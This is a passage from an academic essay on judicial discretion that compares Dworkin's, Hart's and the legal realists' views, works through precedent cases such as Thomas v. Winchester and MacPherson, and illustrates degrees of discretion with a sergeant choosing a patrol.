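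Christie makes accountability central to discretion. He argues that people have discretion when they can expect criticism from those to whom they are accountable, whether or not there are specific standards for judging their choices. Some of the criticism a judge has to answer concerns how she decides. Christie suggests that a legislator might acceptably take his fourteen-year-old daughter's advice on how to vote, but that it would be intolerable for a judge to decide a difficult case that way. The judge would have failed in her duty even if half the profession approved of the result.

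Sharpe, writing from a trial judge's perspective in *The Application and Impact of Judicial Discretion in Commercial Litigation*, denies that flexible legal doctrines let judges choose among equally acceptable results. He says judges must find the result that best fits identifiable rules and principles. Litigants may expect this even when no appeal is possible. But a litigant can more easily hold a judge to searching conscientiously for the right result than to finding it. If the judge has done so and still decides against the litigant, he can only complain that she got the law wrong.

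For Dworkin, that complaint is the important one. He had already tied discretion to people's rights in a 1963 article, which Reynolds examined in *Dworkin as Quixote* (1975). On that account, someone has discretion if the standards allow any decision he wishes and nobody else involved has a right to claim a particular one. Tom claims a particular decision, and if his contract is valid, a judge who refuses to enforce it has denied him something he had a right to, however hard she tried and however many lawyers agree with her.

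Levenbook (1981), in *Discretion and Dispositive Concepts*, notes that Dworkin moves between asking whether the contract is valid, which party is entitled to win, and which decision the judge is obligated to make. These questions can have different answers. Levenbook cites the rule that appeal courts generally treat an error as waived if the appellant does not argue it, so a court may have no duty to correct a decision that gets the law wrong. Blame is a further question, because a judge may be blameless whichever way she decides even though the law requires one decision. So the reply on Greenawalt's behalf shows that she is free from a certain kind of reproach, but not that the law has left her free to decide either way, as his definition requires.

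Foy's proposal for statutes has a similar problem. He thinks that a judge who finds two readings plausible, and no persuasive reason to prefer either, should be able to declare them equally defensible in law and make a prudent choice. But the judge may have missed the better argument. Foy points out that the law of evidence handles uncertainty differently. If a jury can't tell whether a traffic light was red, the burden of proof determines who wins, so the jury is not free to choose. His argument for candor is stronger. If judges must always present the usual methods as decisive, some will hide their real reasons.

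Greenawalt (1992) returned to these questions at book length in *Law and Objectivity*. In the first part, he examined skepticism about whether existing law provides determinate answers to legal problems, considering broad statutory and constitutional standards and common-law principles as well as rules. Correct answers have their own chapter near the end, after one on the law's relation to cultural morality, economic efficiency and sound political morality. It makes sense to treat the two topics separately, because legal materials might fail to determine an answer that moral argument could still show to be correct. Dworkin would see less of a gap between determinate and correct answers, because he thought that political morality helps determine what the law already is.

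### Two divisions of opinion about Tom's contract

Suppose a hundred informed lawyers have studied everything relevant to Tom's contract, and half think it is valid and half do not. No procedure will settle the matter, and neither decision would widely count as a failure of duty. Under the three conditions, this is about as clear a case of discretion as there is.

Much depends, however, on why the lawyers are divided. They might all find the arguments nearly balanced and lean slightly one way or the other. Or they might form two confident camps, in which case all hundred believe that the judge has a duty to reach a particular decision, and their division is poor evidence that the law leaves her free. It would be better evidence if many of the lawyers said that neither side had the stronger case, which Dworkin expected to be rare. If the legal system had the conservative rule about vague statutes,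 an even split would favor Tom, because it would suggest that the statute does not indisputably cover his contract.

Now suppose ninety of the lawyers think the contract invalid and ten think it valid. Still, no procedure proves the ten wrong. Whether a judge who sided with them would seem to have failed in her duty depends on their reasons. If they have a serious argument about the purpose of the statute, most of the ninety might call her decision mistaken but honest. If they have overlooked a binding precedent, the ninety might well call it incompetent. Someone who measures discretion by freedom from reproach will probably say that the judge has less of it here than in the evenly divided case, but can't tell how much less from the number of dissenters alone.

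For Dworkin, the numbers affect only how confident she should be. The disagreement of ninety colleagues gives her a strong reason to check her reasoning, but if she still believes the ten are right after checking, she has a duty to enforce the contract. This seems right about what she should do. But the ninety can fairly expect a fuller explanation from her than if the profession were evenly divided, and in that respect she is more constrained.

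## The legal realists on how tightly law constrains judges

Judges face several pressures that don't come from legal rules, such as the need to explain a decision to other lawyers. The American legal realists, a loose group of judges, practitioners and professors who were most active in the 1920s and 1930s, tried to describe these pressures. They studied what courts do and distrusted the reasons courts give. The realists disagreed with one another, and some thought judges have much less freedom than the rules alone would suggest, although critics often credit the realists with the view that law hardly constrains judges.

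### Hutcheson and Frank on hunches

In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) described how he decided cases as a federal trial judge in Texas. As a young lawyer, he had expected judges to sort the facts into the right legal category and read off the answer. An older judge shocked him by announcing that he would think over a hard case and wait for his hunch. After eleven years on the bench, Hutcheson admitted that he did the same in difficult cases, studying all the material and then brooding until he felt which side should win. In one patent case, he had to decide whether a device showed real invention or only a mechanical advance. He told the lawyers that he would wait to see whether "an answering flash" came. It did, and he wrote an opinion to support the hunch.

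Hutcheson called such an opinion an apologia. On his account, the judge decides by feeling and then searches for a legal category to support the result. The search is limited because the judge must at least appear reasonable. He can only come close to inventing a category, since any new one must fit among the existing ones.

Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal judge, drew a more skeptical theory from the same observation. Miller, in *Judicial Preference*, quotes Frank's 1930 claim that judging begins with "a conclusion more or less vaguely formed", for which the judge then tries to find premises. Hutcheson trusted the hunch to lead a good judge to the just result, but Frank wanted to know what produces the hunch. He thought legal rules were one influence among many, along with the judge's politics and small personal reactions, such as a dislike of witnesses with a certain cough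 or twang. These reactions affect which witnesses the judge believes, and so what he takes the facts to be.

Frank cited a survey of New York City's magistrates from 1914 to 1916. One magistrate discharged only one of 546 people charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 not guilty. Differences between the defendants may explain some of this gap, but it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

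Frank thought that legal reasons still had some influence on a judge after the hunch. A judge who can't find acceptable premises for a conclusion, he argued, will reject it and try another, unless he is arbitrary or mad. How much this constrains the judge depends on how easily he can find such premises. Frank recalled that a former president of the American Bar Association advised him to make the judge want to decide in his favor, and told him he would almost always find plenty of cases to cite.

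A judge's having a hunch before she has reasons is only weak evidence that law constrains judges loosely. After years of legal training, her hunch may already reflect the law, much as an experienced doctor's first impression may reflect medical knowledge. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats intuition as a skill that, when good, repeatedly guides people to the correct path. If that is right, hunches can succeed or fail by some standard, and a judge who relies on them is not simply doing as she likes.

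### Llewellyn on precedent

Karl Llewellyn, who taught law at Columbia, was more interested in the techniques that lawyers share. In *The Bramble Bush* (Llewellyn, 1930), he told students that American courts use two contradictory doctrines of precedent. Under the strict doctrine, a judge has the power to decide only what is before him, so a later court can re-examine an old case and limit its rule to something close to its facts. In an extreme version, which he thought amounted to overruling the case, the rule would apply only to redheaded people named Walpole in pale magenta Buicks. Under the loose doctrine, a court has settled every point on which it chose to rest its decision, no matter how broadly it stated the point or how little the facts required it.

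Judges use the strict doctrine to escape precedents they dislike and the loose one to build on precedents they welcome, sometimes in the same opinion. Llewellyn thought that lawyers recognize both techniques as legitimate, and that whichever value a later court gives a precedent will be "respectable, traditionally sound, dogmatically correct". He therefore advised students to read each case twice, once for the most a friendly court could make of it and once for the least a hostile court would have to accept.

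*Thomas v. Winchester*, which New York's highest court decided in 1852, shows how much room these techniques leave. Ten years earlier, in *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English court had rejected the claim of a coach driver hurt when a badly maintained mail coach broke down. The man responsible for maintaining the coach had made his contract with someone else, so he owed the driver nothing. American courts soon followed *Winterbottom*, as *Reason and Precedent in the Law* recounts, which made the case of Mary Ann Thomas difficult for the New York court. She had nearly died in 1843 after her husband bought her a medicine labeled as extract of dandelion. The jar contained belladonna, a poison. Winchester's business had mislabeled it and sold it to a dealer, and the Thomases got it through a local druggist. They had no contract with Winchester, but the court made him pay because his carelessness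 had put human life in imminent danger. The court also remarked that a careless wagon builder would owe nothing to a stranger later hurt in the wagon.

Later courts could take at least three rules from this decision. The narrowest covers mislabeled poisons. A broader one covers things dangerous by nature, such as poisons, guns and explosives. The broadest covers anything likely to endanger life if made carelessly. The table gives the result of each rule when a careless seller's product harms a stranger.

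| What the seller sold | Mislabeled poisons only | Things dangerous by nature | Anything dangerous if badly made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belladonna labeled as cough syrup | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A gun that fires when dropped | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| A car with a rotten wheel | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
| A pen that leaks on a shirt | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |

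New York's judges used both techniques. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), they refused to extend *Thomas* to a defective iron wheel on a circular saw, reasoning that the wheel, unlike poison, was not dangerous in itself. In *Devlin v. Smith* (1882), they held the builder of a faulty scaffold liable. Then in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Benjamin Cardozo adopted the broadest rule and held a carmaker liable to a man who had bought his car from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel collapsed. The remark about the wagon builder seemed to count against this result, but a judge using the strict doctrine could set it aside because the 1852 case did not involve a wagon, while still reading the rest of the opinion loosely.

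Under every one of these readings, the seller of the belladonna is liable and the seller of the pen is not. If Llewellyn was right that each reading was legitimate, the permitted set in the car case contained both results. A follower of Dworkin could reply that lawyers may accept a technique in general even if it isn't sound in every case, and that Cardozo may have had the better argument. The table shows that the accepted techniques left some cases open to argument and others closed, but it doesn't settle this disagreement.

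Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, points out that narrowing a precedent may give later judges more room or less, depending on the surrounding law. If New York's courts had confined *Thomas* to poisons, for instance, a judge in a later car case would not have been bound by *Thomas* but would have had to contend with *Winterbottom*.

### Constraint as obligation and constraint as cause

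Llewellyn also thought that precedent binds some judges more tightly than others. The strict doctrine is hard to use because the judge has to look past the language of an old opinion and show that it was beside the point. An unskilled judge can't do this, so the past binds him, while a skillful judge "has the knife in hand" and can free himself. This may well be true, but it can't be a claim about what the law requires of them, because two judges on the same court have the same legal duties regardless of skill.

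People use "constraint" to mean either what the law obliges a judge to do or what training, habit, ability and temperament make the judge likely to do, and the two are easy to confuse. In *The Problem of Judicial Discretion*, Kronman (1986) attributes to Llewellyn's later writings the view that judges belong to a professional community whose shared understandings limit their decisions. A judge in this tradition sees himself as "able to say only certain things and forbidden to say others", a description that combines a causal limit ("able") with an obligation ("forbidden").

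Causal constraint comes in degrees. If one judge would read a certain kind of precedent narrowly in 95 of every 100 similar cases and another would do so in 60, habit constrains the first judge more tightly. A researcher with enough decisions to study could estimate these rates, as the survey of magistrates roughly did.

But these figures would not show how tightly the law binds either judge. Suppose a statute allows sentences of two to twenty years for some crime, and a judge gives everyone five. Anyone who knows her can predict the sentence, although the law leaves her a wide choice. The magistrates may illustrate the reverse. The same law on intoxication presumably bound them all, yet the result would have been hard to guess without knowing who would hear the case. Notes in the third edition of Hart's book, printed with *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, add that judges may know what the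 law requires and decline to apply it. Similarly, an AI model's training may make it likely to act in a certain way whatever its instructions require, so predictable behavior would not show how tightly those instructions bind it.

Even widespread agreement among judges may have little to do with legal duty. Frank described a study of drunk drivers who had run people over. Georgia courts treated such recklessness as assault with intent to kill, while Iowa courts required proof of an actual purpose to kill. But Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was mild and Iowa's was stiff, so these opposite readings of the assault statute led to roughly similar punishments. Frank concluded that the courts had started from the punishment they thought adequate. If so, the punishments were alike because the judges had similar views about drunk drivers, and a person could have predicted them without knowing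 which reading of the statute was correct.

The two kinds of constraint do affect each other. Llewellyn observed that when people do something regularly, it comes to seem right, and others resent its absence. In this way, the habit of following precedent became a legal norm. There are also good reasons for the norm, since it gives a new judge the benefit of his predecessors' experience, checks bias, and lets people plan their affairs. Hart likewise thought that a rule binding the courts exists only while most judges accept it. A shared practice can therefore help create a duty, but a stronger habit doesn't necessarily make the duty stricter. If the share of judges who follow precedent rose from 90 to 99 percent, those who already had a duty to follow it would have the same duty as before.

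The realists' evidence therefore supports a graded account of what influences judges, but not of what standards require.

### Hart's game of "scorer's discretion"

Hart thought that some realists had confused the existence of rules with the prediction of decisions. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he imagined a game whose players use a scoring rule to keep score themselves. They then appoint an official scorer whose rulings nobody can overturn, and in that sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule hasn't changed. Like Dworkin's umpire, the scorer still has a duty to apply it and may get it wrong, and a player who disagrees with a ruling is applying the same rule unofficially.

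Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer can't make a mistake, and the players can only predict the rulings. An ordinary game could turn into this one if the scorer rejected the scoring rule and the players went along with it. Hart argued that the same could happen to a legal system whose highest court has the last word, but that this possibility doesn't show that it has happened.

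He also answered those who emphasized judges' hunches. A good chess player often moves a bishop without thinking about the rules. Unlike a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square, she is still following a rule, because she would cite it if challenged and would criticize anyone who broke it. A judge who reaches a result intuitively can be following the law in the same way.

This reply shows that judges' reliance on hunches does not imply an absence of rules, but it is less effective against Hutcheson's account of how judges write opinions. Hart admitted that judges might in principle decide by hunch and then pick a rule as a pretense, and that some decisions may be like this. He said it was "surely evident" that most are not, but he offered no evidence, and Hutcheson, a federal judge, had admitted in print to doing something close to it.

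In a footnote, Hart names Llewellyn as his target and cites a line from *The Bramble Bush* that, apart from their value as "pretty playthings", rules matter only as far as they help people predict what judges will do. Taken literally, this makes law a game of scorer's discretion. This view of rules helps a client who wants to know what will happen, but a judge can't find out how to decide by predicting her own decision.

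The objection is much weaker against the account of precedent. When Llewellyn called certain uses of a case legitimate and traditionally sound, he was applying standards that a judge can fail to meet. In another passage, which Reynolds quotes, Llewellyn asked whether the law's ambiguities make the judge a despot. He answered that the judge can throw the decision this way or that, "But not freely", whereas a scorer in Hart's second game can decide freely.

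Some of Hart's objection still applies. Llewellyn wrote that in most doubtful cases, the precedents remain ambiguous until the court has decided whether it welcomes them. In those cases, the court's preference seems to determine how it reads the precedents, with little influence in the other direction. But Hart also believed that courts have to choose where the rules are open-textured, and he said that the rule-sceptic was welcome "at the fringe". They seem to have differed mainly over how much of a court's work falls within that fringe.

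### Whether anyone held the view that Dworkin attacked

In his first article on discretion, published in 1963, Dworkin said that a judge with discretion may rest a decision on personal preference. He considered the doctrine of judicial discretion dangerous and mistaken, and cited Llewellyn, Cardozo, Hart, Roscoe Pound and Morris Cohen as believers in it. Reynolds replied that none of the five held the view Dworkin described, and compared him to Don Quixote attacking windmills. Reynolds argued that lawyers almost never use "discretion" in Dworkin's sense and instead use it for judgment under implicit standards, which is close to Dworkin's first weak sense.

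Reynolds first cited dictionaries. The Oxford English Dictionary records a sense of uncontrolled power, as when a city surrenders at the conqueror's discretion, and a sense of prudence, as in "years of discretion". A standard law dictionary describes judicial discretion as "bounded by the rules and principles of law". He then quoted more than a dozen court opinions and said that hundreds of others were similar. A Washington court, for example, denied in 1945 that discretion means "a power of free decision". He conceded that a few courts had described it more loosely, including an Oregon court that spoke of questions "controlled by the personal judgment of the court".

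Reynolds also pointed out that appeal courts reverse judges for abuse of discretion. He argued that there would be nothing to abuse if discretion allowed judges to follow personal preference. This is a good argument against unlimited freedom, but some of the cases he cited suggest that judges are free within limits. One California court found abuse where a judge "exceeds bounds of reason", and another said there is no abuse if any evidence supports the decision. Many different decisions could pass these tests. The phrase "abuse of discretion" is consistent with either of two explanations: the law permits all of these decisions, or it requires one and appeal courts decline to correct small errors.

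The five authors' texts support Reynolds well on the question of personal preference. Cardozo admitted that a judge's taste or training may sometimes control the outcome. Reynolds in effect separated the causes of a decision from the judge's obligations, pointing out that Cardozo was describing what happens and still thought judges had a duty to follow objective standards. Frank and Hutcheson are not among the five, and Reynolds accepted that rule-sceptics, as Hart described them, did seem to hold something like the view Dworkin attacked.

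Reynolds's case is weaker for Hart. He concluded that Hart and Dworkin disagreed only about how to use a word. Hart never took discretion to mean doing as one pleases. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, analyzes a 1956 paper in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of determinate rules, and described it as reasoned and constrained. But in the chapter that Reynolds used, Hart said that officials who set a "fair rate" for an industry can't treat the question as having "one uniquely correct answer". He and Dworkin also disagreed about how often the law leaves a lawsuit open, which is more than a disagreement about a word. Hart did believe that judges sometimes have strong discretion, as Dworkin defined it in 1972.

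Later writers have defended an even stronger view. Miller argues that legal rules sometimes conflict without either overriding the other, and that moral reasons may fail to settle the conflict. The judge may then properly decide by personal preference, within the range the law leaves open. One of Miller's examples is *Morrison v. Thoelke*, a 1963 Florida case in which the court found persuasive arguments on both sides and lamented that it had to choose.

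Reynolds therefore shows that Dworkin's 1963 article misdescribed most of its targets, but he doesn't show that nobody believed in strong discretion as Dworkin later defined it. Some of the quotations Reynolds uses also fit Dworkin's first weak sense of discretion less well than he thought. Cardozo wrote that a judge, "even when he is free, is still not wholly free", which sounds more like partial freedom than a difficult duty. It is harder to tell what kind of limits Cardozo had in mind, because he lists both causes and obligations, including the example of other judges, the collective judgment of the profession and a duty to follow the spirit of the law.

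## Limited discretion, and whether degrees reduce to yes-or-no questions

Cardozo's judge, who is free but not wholly free, seems to be somewhere between being bound and having strong discretion. Dworkin saw no need for this middle position. In footnote 21 of "The Model of Rules", he wrote that "limited" discretion causes no special difficulty once we remember that discretion is relative. Suppose a lieutenant tells a sergeant to choose "amongst" experienced men. We might say that the sergeant has limited discretion in picking his patrol, or that he has full discretion to pick among the experienced men and, by implication, none to go outside them. The second description fits the order just as well and uses only the two conditions Dworkin already had, since the sergeant is bound to choose experienced men but free to decide which ones.

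### Counting patrols

For example, suppose the sergeant has ten soldiers, seven experienced and three recruits, and must send five on patrol. Let O be the set of all 252 possible patrols, and let P be the set of permitted ones. The size of P depends on the sergeant's order.

| The lieutenant's order | Patrols in P | Share of all patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Take any five men | 252 | 100% |
| Take five men, at least four of them experienced | 126 | 50% |
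| Take five of the seven experienced men | 21 | 8.3% |
| Take the five most experienced men (no ties) | 1 | 0.4% |

Each patrol is either in P or out of it. If P contains only one patrol, the order binds the sergeant completely. If P is the same as O, the order leaves him completely free. If P is smaller than O but has more than one member, he has limited discretion, and its degree is the number of patrols in P.

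The same method shows how an order can bind the sergeant on one issue and leave him free on another. An order settles an issue if the answer is the same for every permitted patrol. When the sergeant must take five of the seven experienced men, the order settles how many recruits go, because the answer is always none. It does not settle which two experienced men stay behind, since he may leave any of the 21 possible pairs.

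The order to take at least four experienced men only partly binds the sergeant on how many recruits go, because he may take one or none, but no more. Dworkin could again divide the issue, saying that the order settles whether more than one recruit may go but leaves open whether to take one or none. Any order that sharply defines the permitted options can be divided this way, because the sergeant must stay within those options but may choose any of them. This shows that we can describe every such order in Dworkin's terms, but it doesn't show that the sergeant really faces two separate questions.

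The footnote also doesn't show that degrees of discretion are unreal. A basketball team's lead depends only on which shots went in, but some leads are still bigger than others. Someone can accept everything Dworkin wrote and still say that an order permitting 126 patrols leaves more discretion than one permitting 21. Dworkin needs to reject only the stronger claim that an order can forbid a particular patrol more or less tightly.

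One way to test the stronger claim is to ask whether the sergeant could disobey a little, by choosing a patrol that only partly belongs to the set of permitted patrols. How bad his disobedience is is a separate question. If he must take five experienced men, taking one recruit is a smaller departure than taking three, and the lieutenant will probably be less angry about it. But he has disobeyed either way, just as drivers who go 56 and 90 miles an hour have both broken a 55-mile limit.

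### A permitted set with a vague edge

Suppose six of the ten men are clearly experienced and three are clearly recruits. The tenth, Webb, has served for eight months and once came under fire for a few minutes. The lieutenant orders the sergeant to take five experienced men. Six possible patrols contain only clearly experienced men, so they clearly comply. Another fifteen consist of Webb and four of those men, and it is unclear whether they comply. The other 231 include at least one recruit and clearly violate the order.

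If the sergeant takes Webb, who is only somewhat experienced, we could say that he has disobeyed a little, but we could also describe the case in two other ways. Webb may either count as experienced or not, and the sergeant has to judge which, as in Dworkin's first weak sense of discretion. Or the order may not settle whether Webb counts, in which case there is no answer to whether the sergeant disobeyed, which is different from saying that he disobeyed slightly. Webb's experience is a matter of degree, but it doesn't follow that the order binds the sergeant to a degree. An order to take only men with a year's service would also depend on a quantity, and it would exclude Webb completely.

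The circumstances may also settle whether a vague word applies. Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, describes how Hart came to accept this. In 1958 Hart traced the uncertainty of rules to the penumbra of general words. He later wrote that a rule's obvious or agreed purpose can make it determinate even where the conventions of language do not. For example, if everyone knows that the lieutenant wants men who can find their way around the district, Webb may well count as experienced for this patrol because he grew up there.

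Even if nothing settles Webb's case, a distinction can have borderline cases and still be real. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, but noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Similarly, an order to take the five longest-serving men clearly binds the sergeant and an order to take any five clearly doesn't, even if other orders are hard to classify. But clear cases don't prove that discretion is binary. Some days are clearly hot and others clearly cold, yet temperature comes in degrees, so borderline cases are compatible with both accounts.

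### Standards that weigh without excluding

Dworkin's footnote also considers a sergeant ordered to "take experience into account". This order permits all 252 patrols, as would an order to take any five men. The sergeant could think about experience and still send all three recruits, perhaps because the other men are exhausted. But this order requires him to consider experience, and a list of permitted patrols leaves that requirement out.

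Dworkin's answer was that the sergeant must consider experience but has full discretion over what else to consider, such as fitness or morale. This turns the yes-or-no question into one about his reasoning. We can represent this by treating each option as a patrol together with a way of choosing it. Under the order, he may send a certain five men after considering their experience, but he may not send the same five after drawing names from a helmet.

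It is harder to say whether he could disobey this order a little. He might think about experience for ten seconds, or count it for almost nothing. If the order merely sets some minimum, then whether ten seconds is enough may be unclear in the same way as whether Webb is experienced. But an authority can also require more or less weight. Suppose one place on the patrol is left, and the sergeant scores two candidates out of ten. Adams gets 8 for experience and 4 for fitness, and Brown gets 2 for experience and 8 for fitness. If w is the share of the total that depends on experience, and fitness makes up the rest, their totals are:

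- Adams: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- Brown: 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

The totals are equal when w, the weight on experience, is 0.4. Adams wins if the weight is higher, and Brown wins if it is lower. An order that leaves the weight to the sergeant therefore permits him to take either man. An order to give experience at least half the weight requires him to take Adams. So a requirement about weight can also produce a permitted set, which contains every man whom at least one permitted weight would put first.

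Suppose the lieutenant requires the sergeant to give experience a weight of at least 30 percent. The sergeant may still take either man, but the lieutenant has demanded more of him than if he had left the weight open. A graded account can easily describe this as a tighter standard that excludes no one. Dworkin could reply that the sergeant is bound not to use a weight below 30 percent and free to use any weight above it. This works in principle, but real sergeants don't use numerical weights, and nobody could tell whether one had given experience 28 percent or 32. If the order is about which men to take, anyone can look at the patrol and see whether the sergeant obeyed. If it is about weights, whether he obeyed may have a yes-or-no answer that even he doesn't know.

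### Unequal support, and the sentencing judge

An authority can also permit several options while favoring one. Suppose the lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men, but advises him to take experienced ones. If the sergeant takes recruits, he has ignored advice, but he hasn't disobeyed even a little. His position still differs somewhat from that of a sergeant who received no advice.

In his 1972 reply to Raz, Dworkin distinguished what a person has a duty to do from what the person ought to do, all things considered. We may think that someone ought to give to a particular charity without thinking that he has a duty to. If he has a duty, others can demand that he comply and may sometimes propose a sanction if he doesn't, but neither response is appropriate if he only ought to do it. Dworkin wrote that when a judge has no duty to decide either way, we must be content to speak of what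 the judge ought to do. Whether the judge has a duty is then still a yes-or-no question, even though the reasons for choosing one permitted option over another can be stronger or weaker.

Judges are in this position when they sentence within a statutory range, which Dworkin accepted as real discretion. Nobody has a right to a particular sentence, and the judge's task is to choose the best one overall. If sentences come in whole months, a range of two to twenty years contains 217 possible sentences, and a range of two to three years contains 13. In both cases, the judge must stay within the range and is free inside it, so sentencing fits the footnote well.

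The prison sentences within a statutory range are rarely equally well supported. Suppose a statute allows 24 to 240 months for burglary, and a first offender took a bicycle from an open garage. A sentence of 30 months might be easy to defend, while 230 months would be outrageous. If the range is the only standard that binds the judge, then a judge who imposes 230 months has chosen very badly without violating any duty about the length of the sentence.

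Dworkin could reply that the law may also require the punishment to fit the crime, which would put a sentence of 230 months outside the permitted set. But he would also have to say that the law either forbids or merely counts against each sentence between 30 and 230 months, and there is no natural place to draw the line. On a graded account, the law's case against a sentence gets stronger as the sentence gets longer. This seems to describe the reasons better, but it is less useful to an appeal court, which needs a line because it has to either let the sentence stand or set it aside.

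### Hart's intermediate place

Hart also counted sentencing as an exercise of discretion. He discussed discretion most fully in *Discretion*, an essay he wrote in November 1956 for a group of Harvard professors. It was first published in 2013, after Shaw found copies in two of the professors' papers. Hart began with five questions and separated the question of what discretion is from the questions of whether a legal system must tolerate it and what values it threatens or promotes. He set aside a colleague's question about the psychological conditions for using discretion well because he expected the question to disappear once people understood what discretion is.

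Hart distinguished express discretion, which lawmakers deliberately give to officials, from tacit discretion, which an official has when he tries to apply a rule that was meant to settle the matter and finds that it doesn't. Discretion in sentencing is express, while discretion in disputes about how to read a statute is usually tacit. The distinction depends on whether lawmakers meant to leave more than one option in the permitted set, not on how many options the set contains.

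Shaw explains that Hart used everyday examples to illustrate discretion's "intermediate place" between whim and clear rules. Someone who chooses a martini over a sherry because he likes it better is not exercising discretion, since he doesn't claim that any principle justifies his choice. Someone who wants to sharpen a pencil and finds a knife, three spoons and two forks in a drawer isn't exercising discretion either, because taking the knife is the only sensible thing to do. Dajović recounts Hart's example of a young hostess deciding whether to use her best knives at her first dinner party. The knives are beautiful old silver and suit the table, but they are heavy. She has no obvious answer, as the person with the pencil did, but she could offer a critic reasons for her choice, which the martini drinker could not.

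Something can have an intermediate place without being a matter of degree. Cycling, for example, is between walking and driving but isn't a mixture of them. Discretion can be like this too, because Hart's two extremes differ from it in different ways. The martini drinker doesn't have to justify his choice, and the person with the pencil has only one sensible option. The hostess has more than one sensible option and should be able to justify her choice.

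Still, Hart described one of the extremes in graded terms. He said there is no discretion when "our aims are as determinate as this" and the situation is as clear as the one with the pencil. Aims can be more or less determinate, and situations more or less clear, so we could imagine a series of cases running gradually from the pencil to the silver knives. Hart didn't say where in such a series discretion begins. He wanted to describe the cases everyone would recognize, and he compared the group to people who can recognize an elephant but can't define one.

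Hart and Dworkin also used different tests. Hart asked whether the proper choice is obvious, and Dworkin asked whether the person has a duty to make a particular choice. Suppose a sergeant is ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol, and he needs an evening's careful thought to work out who they are. Hart could call this an exercise of discretion. Dworkin would call it discretion only in his first weak sense, because the order still requires the sergeant to take five particular men.

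Leiter (2006), in *Beyond the Hart/Dworkin Debate*, points out that the distinction between strong and weak discretion was Dworkin's, not Hart's. Hart doesn't need to hold that a judge with discretion is free of all binding standards, because such standards may narrow the possible decisions without leaving only one. Hart himself wrote of a "limited law-creating discretion". For his criticism of Hart to succeed, Dworkin must therefore show that principles leave only one permitted decision in hard cases, not just that they bind judges. As Miller observes, Hart can't accept that there must always be a single best answer.

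Leiter's point defends Hart well, but it doesn't support a graded account. In the footnote's terms, Hart's judge is bound to stay within a range and free to choose inside it. Hart and Dworkin would then disagree about how often the range contains more than one decision.

### Strong discretion inside a bounded set

Miller argues that judges sometimes have strong discretion and may then choose by personal preference. He defines strong discretion as deciding without a decisive reason, meaning one that settles which option should win. This definition is harder to meet than Dworkin's, because a moral reason outside the law could also be decisive. According to Miller, Raz thinks judges should turn to morality when the law leaves several results open, and should consider which result best fits nearby legal doctrine when morality doesn't decide either. Each step may remove some options, but Miller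 claims that more than one can remain after all of them.

His everyday example is *Morrison v. Thoelke*, a 1963 Florida case. Morrison mailed an offer for some land, and Thoelke mailed back an acceptance but tried to withdraw it before it arrived. There was a contract only if an acceptance takes effect when it is posted rather than when it arrives. No Florida court had decided the question, and courts elsewhere disagreed. The judges still had few options. They couldn't have held, for instance, that an acceptance takes effect a week after posting, because no existing rule supported that. Their opinion includes the remark, "We can choose either rule; but we must choose one," and they chose the moment of posting.

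Miller thinks the arguments for the two rules were evenly balanced, and that moral considerations couldn't settle the choice because the moral duty to keep the agreement depended on whether there was an agreement yet. But the court also said its choice accorded with essential concepts of contract law, and Miller concedes this is a reason based on doctrine. If that reason favored the posting rule even slightly, the arguments were not evenly balanced, and Dworkin could say the court found the right answer but exaggerated how hard it was to find.

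An exact balance is fragile, so incommensurable reasons are more important to Miller's argument. Reasons are incommensurable when they share no common scale, so neither side is stronger and they are not equal either. Miller's example is *Argersinger v. Hamlin* (1972), where the US Supreme Court had to decide whether poor defendants charged with petty offenses have a right to a lawyer. The Court's earlier decisions on the right to a lawyer emphasized equal access to justice and seemed to cover every criminal case, but its decisions on jury trials excluded offenses with a maximum sentence of six months or less. The Court held that nobody may be imprisoned without having had a lawyer at trial. Miller argues that liberty, accuracy, fairness and efficiency supported different rulings, and that even the harms were hard to compare. Justice Lewis Powell noted that losing a driver's license is worse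 for some people than a short stay in jail.

Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, traces this objection to Dworkin to the philosopher John Mackie, who asked in 1977 whether a man named Peter is more like his brother James or his brother John. Peter may resemble James in some ways and John in others, with no objective reason to give one set of resemblances more weight. If so, neither likeness is greater, and one more small resemblance to James wouldn't settle the question. Grant argues that incommensurable options create a "range of reasonableness" in which either decision is reasonable, and that even a large improvement to one option may not make it the only correct choice.

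Dworkin's demand for an argument applies to personal choices too. Miller discusses Dworkin's example of a woman who must choose between a career as a public-interest lawyer in Los Angeles and life on a kibbutz in Israel. Dworkin thought that anyone who tells her not to worry because neither life is better is making a surprising claim about value, and that she is entitled to ask for reasons. He also thought that people comparing interpretations of a statute can almost always form an opinion about which is better. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers incommensurability merely from finding a choice difficult. But being able to form an opinion doesn't show that it is correct. Mackie's example shows how two options can be unequal without either being better, though it doesn't show that legal reasons are often incommensurable.

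Incommensurable reasons don't always leave a judge free to choose, because an authority can settle the choice. Grant describes the case of Ms. Evans, an Englishwoman who began fertility treatment with her partner before her ovaries had to be removed. After they separated, he withdrew his consent to the use of their frozen embryos. A 1990 statute allowed either of them to do this at any time before implantation. An English appeal court called their interests "entirely incommensurable", but the statute settled the case. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the statute, partly because its clear rule spared judges from weighing such interests case by case.

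The same thing can happen to the sergeant. Suppose the lieutenant asks for the most experienced man, and there are three candidates. Clark has served twelve years, with two months under fire. Dunn has served three years, with fourteen months under fire, and Ellis has served two years, with one month under fire. The sergeant can't choose Ellis, because the other two have more experience of both kinds. If length of service and time under fire are incommensurable, neither Clark nor Dunn is more experienced than the other, and the sergeant may take either. If the lieutenant adds that length of service counts first, the sergeant must take Clark.

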